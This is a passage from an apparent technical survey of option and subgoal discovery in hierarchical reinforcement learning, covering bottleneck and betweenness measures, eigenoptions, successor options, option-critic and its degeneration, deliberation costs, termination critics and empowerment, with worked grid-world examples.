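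If each edge has a capacity of 1, the cut between one group and the doorway has a capacity of 4. The cut around the start cell alone also has a capacity of 4, because that cell connects to three neighbours in its group and to the doorway. A common way to break such ties is to favour balanced cuts by choosing the cut with the largest ratio |X||Y| / c(X, Y). This ratio is 4 × 5 / 4 = 5 for the cut at the doorway and 1 × 8 / 4 = 2 for the cut around the start cell. In larger environments, an extension called Segmented Q-Cut divides the states at the bottlenecks it has already found, then looks for more within each part. Menache and colleagues found significant improvements over ordinary Q-learning, mainly early in learning.

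Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, generalize the idea of a bottleneck with a measure that needs no particular start or target. The betweenness of a state v is

B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where the sum runs over all pairs of other states s and t, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between them, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v.

In the small graph, two cells in the same group are adjacent, so no other cell lies between them. Two cells in different groups are two steps apart, and the only shortest path runs through the doorway. There are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, and each adds 1, so the doorway scores 16 and every other cell scores 0.

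Adding a second doorway, also adjacent to all eight cells, gives each of the 16 pairs two shortest paths, one through each doorway, so each doorway scores 16 × ½ = 8. (If the doorways are not adjacent to each other, every ordinary cell also gains ⅛ for the path between them.) An agent that makes an option for every state scoring above 10 would make one before the change and none after it, although the tasks are the same and crossing between the groups still takes two steps.

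The other two scores change similarly. The cut that separates the groups now has a value of 8, so the minimum cut just isolates the start cell, with a value of 5. Successful paths can use either doorway, so neither doorway has to appear on all of them. All three scores measure how hard a state is to avoid in the present layout, so they are good at finding instrumental subtasks but sensitive to small changes to it.

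### Directions instead of places

*A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) uses the same kind of graph to find directions of travel. Let A be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of adjacent states, and let D be the diagonal matrix of each state's number of neighbours. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. An eigenvector e of L assigns a number to each state and satisfies Le = λe, where λ is the eigenvalue. When λ is small, the entries of e change gradually from state to state, so they describe the large-scale shape of the environment.

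The small graph with one doorway has an eigenvector with the value 1 throughout one group, 0 at the doorway and −1 throughout the other group. For a cell in the first group, multiplying by L gives 4 × 1 − 3 × 1 − 0 = 1, which is the cell's value, so λ = 1. This is the smallest eigenvalue apart from 0. The eigenvector for 0 is constant, so it gives no direction.

Each eigenvector supplies a reward for training an option, called an eigenoption. The agent receives

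r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

for moving from s to s′. In the example, an agent in the second group earns 1 for stepping into the doorway and another 1 for stepping into the first group, after which it can gain nothing more. The option may start in any state from which the agent can still collect positive reward, and it ends where the agent cannot. This option therefore passes through the doorway and stops on the far side. Reversing the signs of e gives an option for the return journey.

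An option that stops at the doorway does exist, and it comes from an eigenvector with the value 8 at the doorway and −1 everywhere else. That eigenvector has λ = 9, the largest eigenvalue in the graph, so the method reaches it last because it takes the smallest first. In the four-rooms grid, where Machado and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, the first four eigenoptions also did not end at doorways, and only the fifth ended at the entrance to one. In an open room, which has no bottlenecks, the method still found useful options, such as walking to a corner.

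The researchers measured exploration in an open 10 × 10 grid, an I-shaped maze and the four-rooms grid by computing the diffusion time, the average number of steps that a random walk takes between two randomly chosen states. Adding a few eigenoptions made the diffusion time longer than with primitive actions alone, but adding enough of them made it much shorter. In the four-rooms grid, adding only doorway options also increased the diffusion time. An agent that chooses at random between single steps and walks to a doorway rarely reaches the far corners, because one walk back to a doorway can undo dozens of steps.

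Agents then learned to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. They explored by choosing at random among options and primitive actions, and used Q-learning on this experience to learn a policy over primitive actions. Again, having only a few eigenoptions sometimes hurt performance, and agents did best with 64. With other starts and goals in the four-rooms grid, eigenoptions beat doorway options when the goal was far from a doorway, but doorway options were more competitive when it was close.

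Those gains depended on which states the options led to, not only on how many options there were. The researchers also tested options that led to randomly chosen states, adding them in 24 different orders. Most of these sets increased the diffusion time by several orders of magnitude until there were enough options to reach nearly every state directly. With 64 options, no run with random destinations learned as well as the agents with eigenoptions.

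Atari games have too many states to list, so the researchers replaced the adjacency matrix with a matrix of observed changes. Each row is the change in the console's 1,024 bits of memory from one reading to the next, and a singular value decomposition of 25,000 such rows gives the directions. When each state has its own feature and the agent has sampled every transition once, this method gives the same eigenvectors as L. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one of the resulting options scored 28 points without using the game's reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, some options led to staircases, ropes and doors. These results are only suggestive, because the researchers picked the options out of 1,024 candidates per game and the policies relied on the emulator to look one step ahead.

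### Landmarks in the middle of a region

In *Successor Options*, Tomar, Ramesh and Ravindran (2019) point out that different eigenvectors often lead the agent to the same place. They look instead for landmarks, states from which the agent can easily reach the rest of a well-connected region. A landmark, such as the middle of a room in a building, is close to the opposite of a bottleneck.

Their method describes each state by its successor representation, a list of how often the agent can expect to visit every state in future if it starts there:

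ψ(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′)], with s₀ = s.

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. The agent estimates these values while acting at random. States in the same room lead to similar future states and therefore have similar lists, so a clustering algorithm groups them together. The designer chooses the number of clusters. In each cluster, the state whose list is closest in direction to the cluster's centre becomes the subgoal g. The agent then trains an option using the reward ψ(g, s′) − ψ(g, s) for moving from s to s′. This reward leads the agent towards the states it would visit most if it started from g.

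Tomar and colleagues tested 4 to 10 such options in four grid worlds, with 500 random start-goal pairs in each. An agent that explored by choosing evenly between options and primitive actions spent most of its time near the landmarks, so they had it take many primitive actions for each option, and more of them around landmarks with large clusters. With this change, successor options gave the best learning curves in all four worlds, ahead of eigenoptions and ordinary Q-learning. The comparison is not entirely even, because eigenoptions were tested with a fixed ratio of primitive actions to options, without the adjustment for cluster size.

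Ivanov, Bagaria and Konidaris (2025), in *Discovering Options That Minimize Average Planning Time*, also find landmarks, by treating each option as a new edge of length 1 and trying to minimize the average distance between all pairs of states. Their algorithm, which resembles one for placing warehouses, picks a set of central states, makes one of them a hub, and links the others to it with two-way options. In the four-rooms grid, these options join the centres of the rooms, while eigenoptions join the corners. Averaged over all goals, value iteration converged in fewer passes with the new options than with eigenoptions in the four-rooms grid, two other grids and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

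A different measure of planning effort moves the best stopping place back toward the doorway. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, count how many options an agent has to consider before it reaches its goal, over several tasks. Take two rooms with four possible goals in the right-hand one. An option that starts in the left room should stop in the first cell of the right-hand room. Stopping in the doorway adds a decision to all four tasks, because each needs one more step to the right, and continuing past the first cell takes the agent the wrong way for some of the goals. In a four-rooms experiment, their algorithm learned options that ended at room entrances and allowed planning with as little computation as two hand-designed options did. The argument applies only when there are several tasks, because with one task the best option is the entire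 solution.

### The hardness of choosing the best set

In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) studied how hard it is to find the best set of point options, which each start in one state and end in one state. They defined the best set as the smallest one that lets value iteration converge within a given number of passes. Finding this set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

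The proof uses the set-cover problem of deciding whether k sets from a collection are enough to cover a list of elements. In the proof's graph, each element is a state three steps from the goal, and the first step leads to a state for any set that contains the element. The graph can be solved in two passes only if every element has a shortcut. The most useful shortcuts run from a set's state straight to the goal, because each serves every element in that set. Choosing k shortcuts that serve all the elements is therefore the same as choosing k sets that cover them.

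Approximating the smallest set is also hard. In deterministic environments, a polynomial-time algorithm can stay within a factor of about log n of the smallest set, where n is the size of the problem. In stochastic environments, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much better than adding every candidate option. Adding options one at a time can also fail, since the best single option may not belong to the best pair. Jinnai and colleagues' approximation algorithm takes longer than solving the task itself, so it is mainly useful for checking simpler methods.

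In that check, the researchers tried every combination of up to four options on an 11 × 11 four-rooms grid to find the best sets. The options in those sets started close to the four states with the highest betweenness, and options based on betweenness needed nearly as few passes as the best sets, especially when the sets were small. This is consistent with the finding that doorway options slow random exploration, because a planner compares all the options in each state and ignores the poor ones, while an agent that explores at random has to follow whatever it picks.

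Machado and colleagues modelled their doorway options on those that an algorithm by Solway and colleagues had identified as optimal. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, the 2014 paper on that algorithm, proves that the best hierarchy minimizes the geometric mean of the number of attempts an agent needs to discover the optimal policy for a task. It also reports four behavioural experiments suggesting that human learners discover such hierarchies spontaneously.

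### Large, noisy and continuous environments

All the graph methods need enough experience to build the graph, and many then need a lot of computation. The running time of the algorithm by Ivanov and colleagues grows with the cube of the number of states, although they also give a faster version without the same guarantee. Random exploration may not reach most of the states. When Tomar and colleagues limited episodes to 100 steps in one of their grids, they had to alternate between learning the successor representation and creating temporary options that carried the agent further.

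Noise is another difficulty, because slips add misleading moves to the record. *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) avoids the graph by comparing two estimates of each action's value, one for the state itself and one averaged over all states within a distance of 2. The average is informative in the middle of a room, where the best move tends to be the same in neighbouring cells, but not around a doorway, where the best move differs between them. In each state, the agent uses whichever estimate has the lower free energy, a measure of uncertainty. The method counts how often the agent switches between the estimates on entering each state, and states with many switches become subgoals.

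The method found the doorways in grids of two, three and four rooms even when half of all actions failed. However, it marked states all along a hallway and found only some of the doorways in a nine-room grid. Mesbah and colleagues compared it by eye with a method based on visit counts, because there was no agreed measure, and did not train options from the subgoals. In a continuous version of the two-room world, the switches also gathered around the doorway.

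Ivanov and colleagues handle continuous states by building a graph from visited states that are at least a certain distance apart. They connect near neighbours and run the faster version of their algorithm on the graph. They tested this on a four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state in a U-shaped maze, and on a robot arm. Planning between many pairs of starts and goals took fewer sampled actions with these options than with eigenoptions. The designer still has to choose the minimum distance, which determines how finely the graph divides the state space.

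### When doorway options help learning

Jong and colleagues questioned whether the gains in earlier experiments came from options at all. They used a four-rooms grid of 104 cells, with the start in the upper left room and the goal near the lower right corner. They gave the agent the correct doorways, so it did not have to discover them. After 20 episodes, one agent used experience replay to train four doorway options. Another used the same number of replay updates on the main task and made no options. Both improved markedly over plain Q-learning by the same amount.

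In a second experiment, agents received perfect doorway options. An agent that could use the options everywhere from the first episode did much worse than one with no options. Whenever it picked an option at random, it ended up in a doorway at least five steps from the goal. Agents did better than plain Q-learning if they received the options only after 20 episodes, or if they could not start them in the goal's room. Earlier methods may have avoided this problem because they commonly let an option start only near its subgoal and added it partway through learning.

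A more careful exploration method, optimistic initialization, removed both the harm and the benefit of options. The agent starts with high estimates for every action and lowers them as it gains experience, so it systematically tries everything. Agents with and without options learned equally fast, even when one option led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to try every other action often enough to find out that it was worse.

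Options did help when they replaced primitive actions instead of adding to them. An agent that could use only doorway options outside the goal's room, and only single steps inside it, learned very quickly because it never had to explore the interiors of the other three rooms. But it had to know where the doorways and the goal's room were. An agent that has to discover this must first explore the rooms, and by then it has done most of the exploration that the options were meant to avoid. Jong and colleagues suggest that discovered options would have to generalize. For example, an agent that has searched several empty rooms might learn to walk straight through the next one.

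## Learning options from the task's reward

The graph-based methods first choose subgoals and then train an option for each one. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) combines these two stages. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent starts with untrained options and uses gradient ascent to adjust their policies and termination functions, making small changes in the direction that increases the task's return.

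Bacon and colleagues had three complaints about subgoal methods. Searching for good subgoals is a combinatorial problem, so it scales badly. Training a policy for every subgoal can take as much work as solving the whole task. An option's own reward also doesn't account for what happens after the option ends, which is why the reward-machine option in the earlier example went to the wrong coffee machine.

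### The value equations

Write πₒ(a | s) for option o's policy and βₒ(s) for its termination function. Three equations define the values the agent needs:

Q(s, o) = Σₐ πₒ(a | s) Q(s, o, a)

Q(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) U(o, s′), summing over next states s′

U(o, s′) = (1 − βₒ(s′)) Q(s′, o) + βₒ(s′) V(s′)

The first gives the value of running option o in state s, averaged over the actions it might take. The second gives the value of one such action: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of arriving in the next state with o still running. On arrival, the option either continues, with expected return Q(s′, o), or ends and the high-level policy chooses again, with expected return V(s′).

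Suppose an agent arrives in a doorway where continuing its current option is worth 0.5, choosing an option again is worth 0.7, and the current option terminates with probability 0.2. The value on arrival is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. Raising the termination probability to 0.3 would increase this value to 0.56.

### The two gradients

Bacon and colleagues proved a theorem for each part of the option. If θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the option policies, the gradient of the return with respect to θ is

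Σ d(s, o) Σₐ [∂πₒ(a | s)/∂θ] Q(s, o, a)

where the outer sum runs over all pairs of state and option, and d(s, o) is a discounted count of how often the agent is in s while running o. The update makes an action more likely when it leads to a higher return than the option's other actions. Q(s, o, a) covers the whole rest of the task, including whatever happens under later options, so the agent has no separate subgoal reward to chase.

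If φ stands for the parameters of the termination functions, the gradient is

−Σ d′(s′, o) [∂βₒ(s′)/∂φ] A(s′, o), with A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

where d′(s′, o) counts arrivals in s′ with o still running. The advantage A compares continuing with choosing again. When it is negative, as in the doorway example (0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2), the update makes the option more likely to end there. When it is positive, the update makes the option more likely to continue. This is a gradual version of the rule by Sutton and colleagues that lets an agent interrupt an option whenever a fresh choice is worth more.

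After every primitive action, the agent updates its value estimates and then takes a small step along both gradients. It updates the values faster than the policies and termination functions so that the gradients use reasonably current estimates.

All of this learning depends on the reward. In the office grid, an agent that has never delivered coffee has only received rewards of 0. If its estimates also start at 0, every advantage is 0 and neither update changes anything. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues list this reliance on an informative reward as a weakness of the approach. The reward also has to specify everything the designer wants, since nothing in the method makes any option correspond to a recognizable step such as "get coffee".

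### The options it found

When agents learned four or eight options in the four-rooms grid, the options were most likely to end near doorways. Bacon and colleagues had not told the agents about doorways, so they took this as a sign that return alone can lead to sensible subgoals. However, the goal started in a doorway, so some of the clustering may reflect the goal rather than the walls. The agents with options learned about as fast as agents without them and recovered faster when the goal later moved.

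In Pinball, the agent steers a ball through a maze of obstacles, and the state is the ball's continuous position and velocity. Agents with two, three or four options learned a nearly optimal set of options within 40 episodes. In many successful runs, the agent used one particular option whenever the ball was close to the target.

Bacon and colleagues also trained neural networks with eight options on four Atari games. On three of them, option-critic beat DQN, a method that uses only primitive actions. In a separate run of the submarine game *Seaquest* with only two options, one option specialized in going up and the other in going down.

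The method assumes that every option can start in every state. Bacon and colleagues called this perhaps its biggest remaining limitation.

### How options degenerate

Return depends only on the primitive actions the agent takes. Three agents that walk the same shortest route through the four rooms earn the same return, even if one runs an option from each doorway to the next, another chooses a new option at every cell, and the third runs a single option from start to goal. Gradient ascent on return therefore does not favor the doorway options.

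In practice, option-critic often drifts toward options that last one step or a single option that never ends. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that either outcome reduces the method to ordinary reinforcement learning. One-step options are just primitive actions, and a single option that never ends is just a policy.

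The drift toward one-step options follows from the termination gradient. If the high-level policy always picks the best option, V(s′) equals the largest Q(s′, o) over all options. The advantage is then 0 for the best option and negative for every other, so the update can raise a termination probability but never lower it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, add that during learning some other option often looks better only because the value estimates are noisy.

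*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) explains that an agent can end up relying on a single option because the termination update quickly suppresses whichever option currently looks worse, before the agent has explored it properly. To counter this, the paper adds a reward for options that behave differently from one another and a new termination objective. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) report a milder case in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, where they trained simulated robots with two options each. On the standard running tasks, the robots used one option to gain momentum at the start of an episode and then never used it again.

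### Charging for each switch

Bacon and colleagues had already seen their Atari options become shorter, and countered this by adding 0.01 to the advantage in the termination update. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this kind of correction in *When Waiting is not an Option*. An agent with unlimited computation doesn't need options, but a real agent needs time and effort to choose what to do next. They therefore impose a deliberation cost η whenever the agent ends an option, but none while it follows one.

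If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, a one-step option (κ = 0) costs η per step, while an option with κ = 0.9 costs about 0.11η. Subtracting the cost from the reward changes the termination gradient in one place, where A(s′, o) becomes

A(s′, o) + η

An option now tends to end only if a fresh choice is better by more than η. In the doorway example, where the advantage is −0.2, the update still makes the option more likely to end if η is 0.1, but more likely to continue if η is 0.3. When the current option is the best, the advantage rises from 0 to η, so the update favours continuing.

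The designer has to choose η, and a good choice depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the gaps between the options' values by 10 but leaves η unchanged. If η is too small, the options still shrink. If it is too large, they never end, which is the other kind of degeneration.

In their robot experiments, Klissarov and colleagues found that agents using options with a deliberation cost learned faster and performed better in most environments, but the gains did not grow in proportion to η. The benefit was clearest in an environment where a one-legged robot had to get past slippery blocks of ice. Only the agents with options learned to do this. The environment divides naturally into stretches with and without a block.

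Klissarov and colleagues suggested learning η instead of setting it by hand. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, show why an agent can't do this by maximizing return minus costs: the best cost is always zero. They train the cost toward a separate target,

max{0, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′)}

where the inner maximum runs over all the other options. The target is what the agent would lose by switching from the current option to its best alternative. It is positive when the current option is clearly the best and zero when another is at least as good, so it discourages only the switches that would do harm.

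They tested this in Pinball by moving the target after 250 episodes. The agent with the learned cost succeeded in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost. These averages come from only ten runs per method. Nobody has yet shown that the values and the learned cost, which depend on each other, always converge.

### Ending in predictable places

Harutyunyan and colleagues took termination away from the reward altogether. Their termination critic still learns each option's policy from the reward, but it trains the termination function to minimize

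H(X | o)

the entropy, or unpredictability, of the state X in which option o ends. An option that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0 bits. One that ends in any of four cells with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. The measure pools all the states where the agent starts the option, so a low score requires the option to end in the same place wherever it began.

To follow this objective, the agent learns a model P(x′ | x), the probability that the option will eventually end in state x′ if it is now in x:

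P(x′ | x) = βₒ(x) · 1(x′ = x) + (1 − βₒ(x)) Σ p(y | x) P(x′ | y)

The option either ends in its current state or moves to a next state y, where it again either ends or moves on. The equation has the same form as a value function's, so the agent can learn P with the same methods. Harutyunyan and colleagues derived how P changes when the agent adjusts the termination function. The resulting updates raise the termination probability in states where the option already tends to end and lower it in states from which the option is likely to reach those states.

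Entropy is 0 whenever an option always ends in the same state, whichever state that is, so the objective alone does not determine which state is best. In a small test problem, learning settled on the states that the agent visited most. The objective makes sense only if each option eventually ends, and Harutyunyan and colleagues left open how to guarantee that.

"The Termination Critic" compared its method with option-critic plus a deliberation cost in a four-rooms grid whose goal switched among eight locations. With the deliberation cost, termination probabilities tended to settle at 0 in every state or 1 in every state. The termination critic's options ended in small regions, though not always in just one, and its agents learned faster. In a separate planning test, value iteration generally converged faster with options whose endings were more predictable.

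### Where option-critic's gains come from

In the original four-rooms results and many later ones, agents reached the goal faster when they had more options. Researchers usually credited this to temporal abstraction, the use of actions that last many steps. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) tested that explanation.

The experiments used a four-rooms grid with 104 open cells and a goal in the east doorway. Agents had one, two, four or eight options. Of the grid's five versions, one had no noise, two sometimes made the agent slip to a neighbouring cell, and two sometimes made it jump to a random cell. The reward was either 1 at the goal or −1 per step. Each condition used the original algorithm's settings and 350 agents trained with different random seeds.

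Performance during training depends on both what an agent has learned and how randomly it acts. Liu and Jing therefore froze the trained agents, switched off any random choice of primitive actions, and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, up to a limit of 1,000. The calculation is exact, so the only uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

They first forced every option to end after one step. If temporal abstraction were responsible for the gains, this should have removed them. With the reward of −1 per step, agents with learned termination needed 962 steps with one option and 117 with eight, averaged over the five versions. Agents with one-step options needed 963 and 122. The differences between the two kinds of agent were within the margin of error for every number of options.

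With the reward of 1 at the goal, the effect of learned termination at the end of training depended on the number of options. Learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased the number by 11% to 37% with eight.

Liu and Jing's theory suggests why. The termination gradient moves toward a rule, which they analyse, that ends an option unless continuing is worth strictly more than choosing again. If the high-level policy and this rule use the same values, continuing is never worth more than the best new choice, so the rule ends every option at every step. If the high-level policy also explores, the rule can block that exploration.

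For example, suppose a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a poor one always gives 1/2. With probability 1/16, the first two tries of the good option both give 0, so the agent estimates its value as 0. The high-level policy might otherwise try the good option again, but the rule keeps the poor option running forever because 1/2 is greater than 0. With more options, the rule can block more exploration. It can also help by preventing useless exploration when the current option is already the best.

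### Options stuck on bad actions

Liu and Jing traced the benefit of extra options to a fault in how each option learns. Option-critic's original four-rooms settings make the option policies extremely sensitive to small differences in value. When four actions are equally likely, a single update with an advantage of 0.008 raises the chosen action's probability to about 0.7. The option soon takes that action almost every time, so it stops learning in that state. Because early value estimates are poor, the action it settles on is close to arbitrary.

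They call an option *necrotic* in a state if it has committed to an action there that no optimal policy would take. With the −1 reward and jumps half the time, a typical option was necrotic in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of states in which *every* option was necrotic fell from 59% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. Over the same range, the expected number of steps fell from 960 to 221.

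The extra options therefore served as backups. None was better than a lone option, but they failed in different places. If their failures had been independent, all eight would have been stuck in only 1.5% of states. With eight options, the agent also chose a stuck option in 43% of states even though a working one was available.

A more direct repair is to make each option keep exploring. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes with the reward of 1 at the goal, copied each one, and continued training one copy as before and the other with 10% random primitive actions. They tested both copies without random actions. With one option, the expected number of steps was 306.7 for the copy trained as before and 55.4 for the copy trained with random actions, and all 350 agents improved. They also compared agents trained with and without this exploration, using the −1 reward and options that ended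 at every step.

| Options | Reward of 1 at goal: unchanged | Reward of 1 at goal: exploration restored | −1 per step: no exploration | −1 per step: with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Once the options explored properly, one option did better than eight under both rewards. In Jong and colleagues' experiments with doorway options, better exploration also removed the benefit of options.

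This is strong evidence about one algorithm in one small grid, but weaker evidence about other algorithms and environments. The test for stuck states requires knowing the optimal actions, which is possible in a grid of 104 cells but not in most environments. Liu and Jing also trained neural networks in two continuous versions of the four rooms, where restoring exploration again helped a single option, cutting the number of steps from over 970 to between 156 and 299. The effect of learned termination was unclear. With eight options, it reduced the number of steps by 29% in one environment and increased it by 16% in the other, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect.

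The original Atari agents were also penalized for becoming too deterministic, so the same fault may not explain their results. The theory covers only termination functions trained on return alone, so deliberation costs or the termination critic might do better. Every agent had a single fixed goal. As Wan and Sutton argued, the best option for one task is the entire solution, so a single-goal experiment could not show a benefit from reusing options across tasks.

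### The cost of commitment

An agent with a good set of options can still lose reward if it always waits for each option to end. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two losses, one from not reconsidering an option while it runs and another from training the high-level policy for an agent that never reconsiders.

The example is a grid with an obstacle in the middle, left and right routes to the goal, and a reward of −1 per step. The high-level policy picks subgoals five steps away. Each route has a special cell that moves the agent further along with probability 1/2.

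For an agent that commits to each subgoal, the best high-level policy takes the left route. If the special cell carries the agent past its current subgoal, it has to walk back, so the trip takes 12 steps whether or not the agent is lucky. If the same agent may choose a new subgoal at every step, it doesn't walk back, so it needs 10 steps when lucky and 12 otherwise, or 11 on average.

The best policy for an agent that can reconsider at every step takes the right route, where the special cell is one step from the start and leads to a spot five steps from the goal. If the jump fails, the agent steps off the cell and back on to try again. This adds two steps on average, so the trip averages 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps. An agent that uses the same policy but has to finish every subgoal walks back after a successful jump and always takes 14 steps.

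| High-level policy | Agent finishes each subgoal | Agent reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for finishing each subgoal | −12 | −11 |
| Best for reconsidering | −14 | −8 |

Failing to reconsider lowers the return by 1, from −11 to −12. Training for the wrong way of acting lowers it by another 3, from −8 to −11. Liu and Jing prove that the four returns always come in this order, possibly with ties, in a two-level hierarchy with fixed lower-level policies. In deeper hierarchies, reconsidering can lower the return unless the subtasks meet an extra condition.

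In their remedy, the agent commits to options only to gather experience. While exploring, it follows each option to its end, because long options take it to places that single steps rarely reach. But it trains its high-level values as if it could choose an option at every step, moving Q(s, o) toward r + γ max Q(s′, o′). After training, it does choose at every step.

In a four-rooms grid with four options and a slip probability of 1/3, ordinary option-critic agents averaged 48.8 steps. The same agents averaged 41.8 when allowed to reconsider, and agents trained with the new method averaged 16.5. With eight options, the figures were 28.9, 23.4 and 16.8. Reconsidering also helped a different hierarchical method, which sets intermediate targets for simulated robots. Its success rate in a randomized navigation task rose from 49% to 72% with no further training, but the gain in three other tasks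 was only two or three percentage points.

Agents that reconsidered at every step from the beginning of training did worse, which supports committing to options for exploration. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and Jing's earlier finding that forcing options to end after one step did no harm overall. A possible explanation is that the earlier agents treated each option as finished after one step. In the later framework, an interrupted option must still learn its original, longer task, and the actions after the interruption may come from a different option.

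## Finding skills by maximizing influence over the environment

Option-critic learns nothing while the reward stays at 0. But an agent without a task can still learn what it can do, for example by learning one way to reach each corner of a building. The methods in this section replace the task reward with a measure of how much influence the agent has over its future state.

### Mutual information and empowerment

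Mutual information is the amount that one quantity reveals about another, measured in bits. If H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows X, then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose an agent sets a lamp to "on" or "off", choosing each half the time. If the switch always works, the lamp's state gives 1 bit of information about the agent's choice, which is enough to identify it exactly. If the switch is disconnected, the lamp's state gives 0 bits. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state 10% of the time, its state gives about 0.53 bits.

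An agent that always chooses "on" also scores 0 bits, even with a perfect switch, because it makes no choice for the lamp to reveal. To measure what the agent could do, we have to take the maximum over all the ways it might choose. Information theory calls this maximum the channel capacity. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied it to an agent's actions. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

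Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state after the last one, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on such sequences.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(S′ | A) is 0 and only the entropy of S′ remains. That entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach. On an open grid with four moves and a "stay" action, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits.

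### Two rooms and a doorway

In this example, two rooms of 5 × 5 cells are joined by a one-cell doorway in the middle of the wall between them. The agent has the same five actions, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The table shows the number of cells it can reach from the doorway and from the centre of a room.

| Steps | From the doorway | From a room's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cells (1.58 bits) | 5 cells (2.32 bits) |
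| 2 | 9 cells (3.17 bits) | 13 cells (3.70 bits) |
| 3 | 19 cells (4.25 bits) | 22 cells (4.46 bits) |
| 4 | 29 cells (4.86 bits) | 27 cells (4.75 bits) |
| 5 | 39 cells (5.29 bits) | 30 cells (4.91 bits) |
| 14 | 51 cells (5.67 bits) | 51 cells (5.67 bits) |

With one step, the doorway has low empowerment because walls block two of the four moves. With four steps, its empowerment exceeds the centre's because the agent can move into either room. The cells on either side of the doorway tie with it at 29 reachable cells, but with five steps the doorway alone has the highest empowerment. From 14 steps on, the agent can reach all 51 cells from anywhere, so empowerment is the same in every cell.

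An agent that picked the most empowered cell as its subgoal would therefore choose the centre of a room if the horizon were three steps and the doorway if it were five. The designer sets the horizon, and so decides which states look like subgoals. Betweenness doesn't depend on a horizon, because it counts shortest paths across the whole graph.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv mapped empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. With ten steps, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally highest in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. A local calculation can therefore give some indication of a global property. But Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, that the calculation cannot account for anything beyond its horizon and that nobody has established when the relationship holds in general.

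The designer also decides what counts as a different state. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and let the agent push it. If the state included the box's position, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to 7.79 bits close to it, because the agent could produce more combinations of agent and box positions. If the state included only the agent's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects which parts of the state the agent should try to control.

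In continuous state spaces, an agent that can set its position with perfect precision can produce infinitely many distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* adds noise to the agent's sensor to keep the value finite. *C-STEP* (2026) shows that, for a deterministic agent, a small fixed amount of noise subtracts the same constant from empowerment in every state, so it does not change which states are the most empowered.

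### Fixed plans and reactions

The original definition is open-loop, meaning the agent chooses all n actions in advance and carries them out without observing what happens. In a closed-loop version, it can react along the way. The difference between the two can be very large in a noisy world, although Salge and colleagues expected it to be small in most situations.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid with a safe corridor and an open square. In half of the square's cells, only left and right are safe moves, and in the other half only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a trap. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that follows a fixed plan soon loses track of which kind of cell it is in. Open-loop empowerment, which assumes a fixed plan, is therefore low in the square and falls further as plans get longer. An agent that observes its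 position can cross the square safely and reach more cells the longer it walks.

The same researchers also trained both kinds of agent in a 25 × 25 four-rooms grid where random pushes followed each step. In 25 steps, the open-loop agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states, and the closed-loop agent 45.9. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that a closed-loop measure over the agent's whole path can never be smaller than the original measure, because the policies it covers include fixed plans and the path includes the final state.

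### Seeking influence and learning skills

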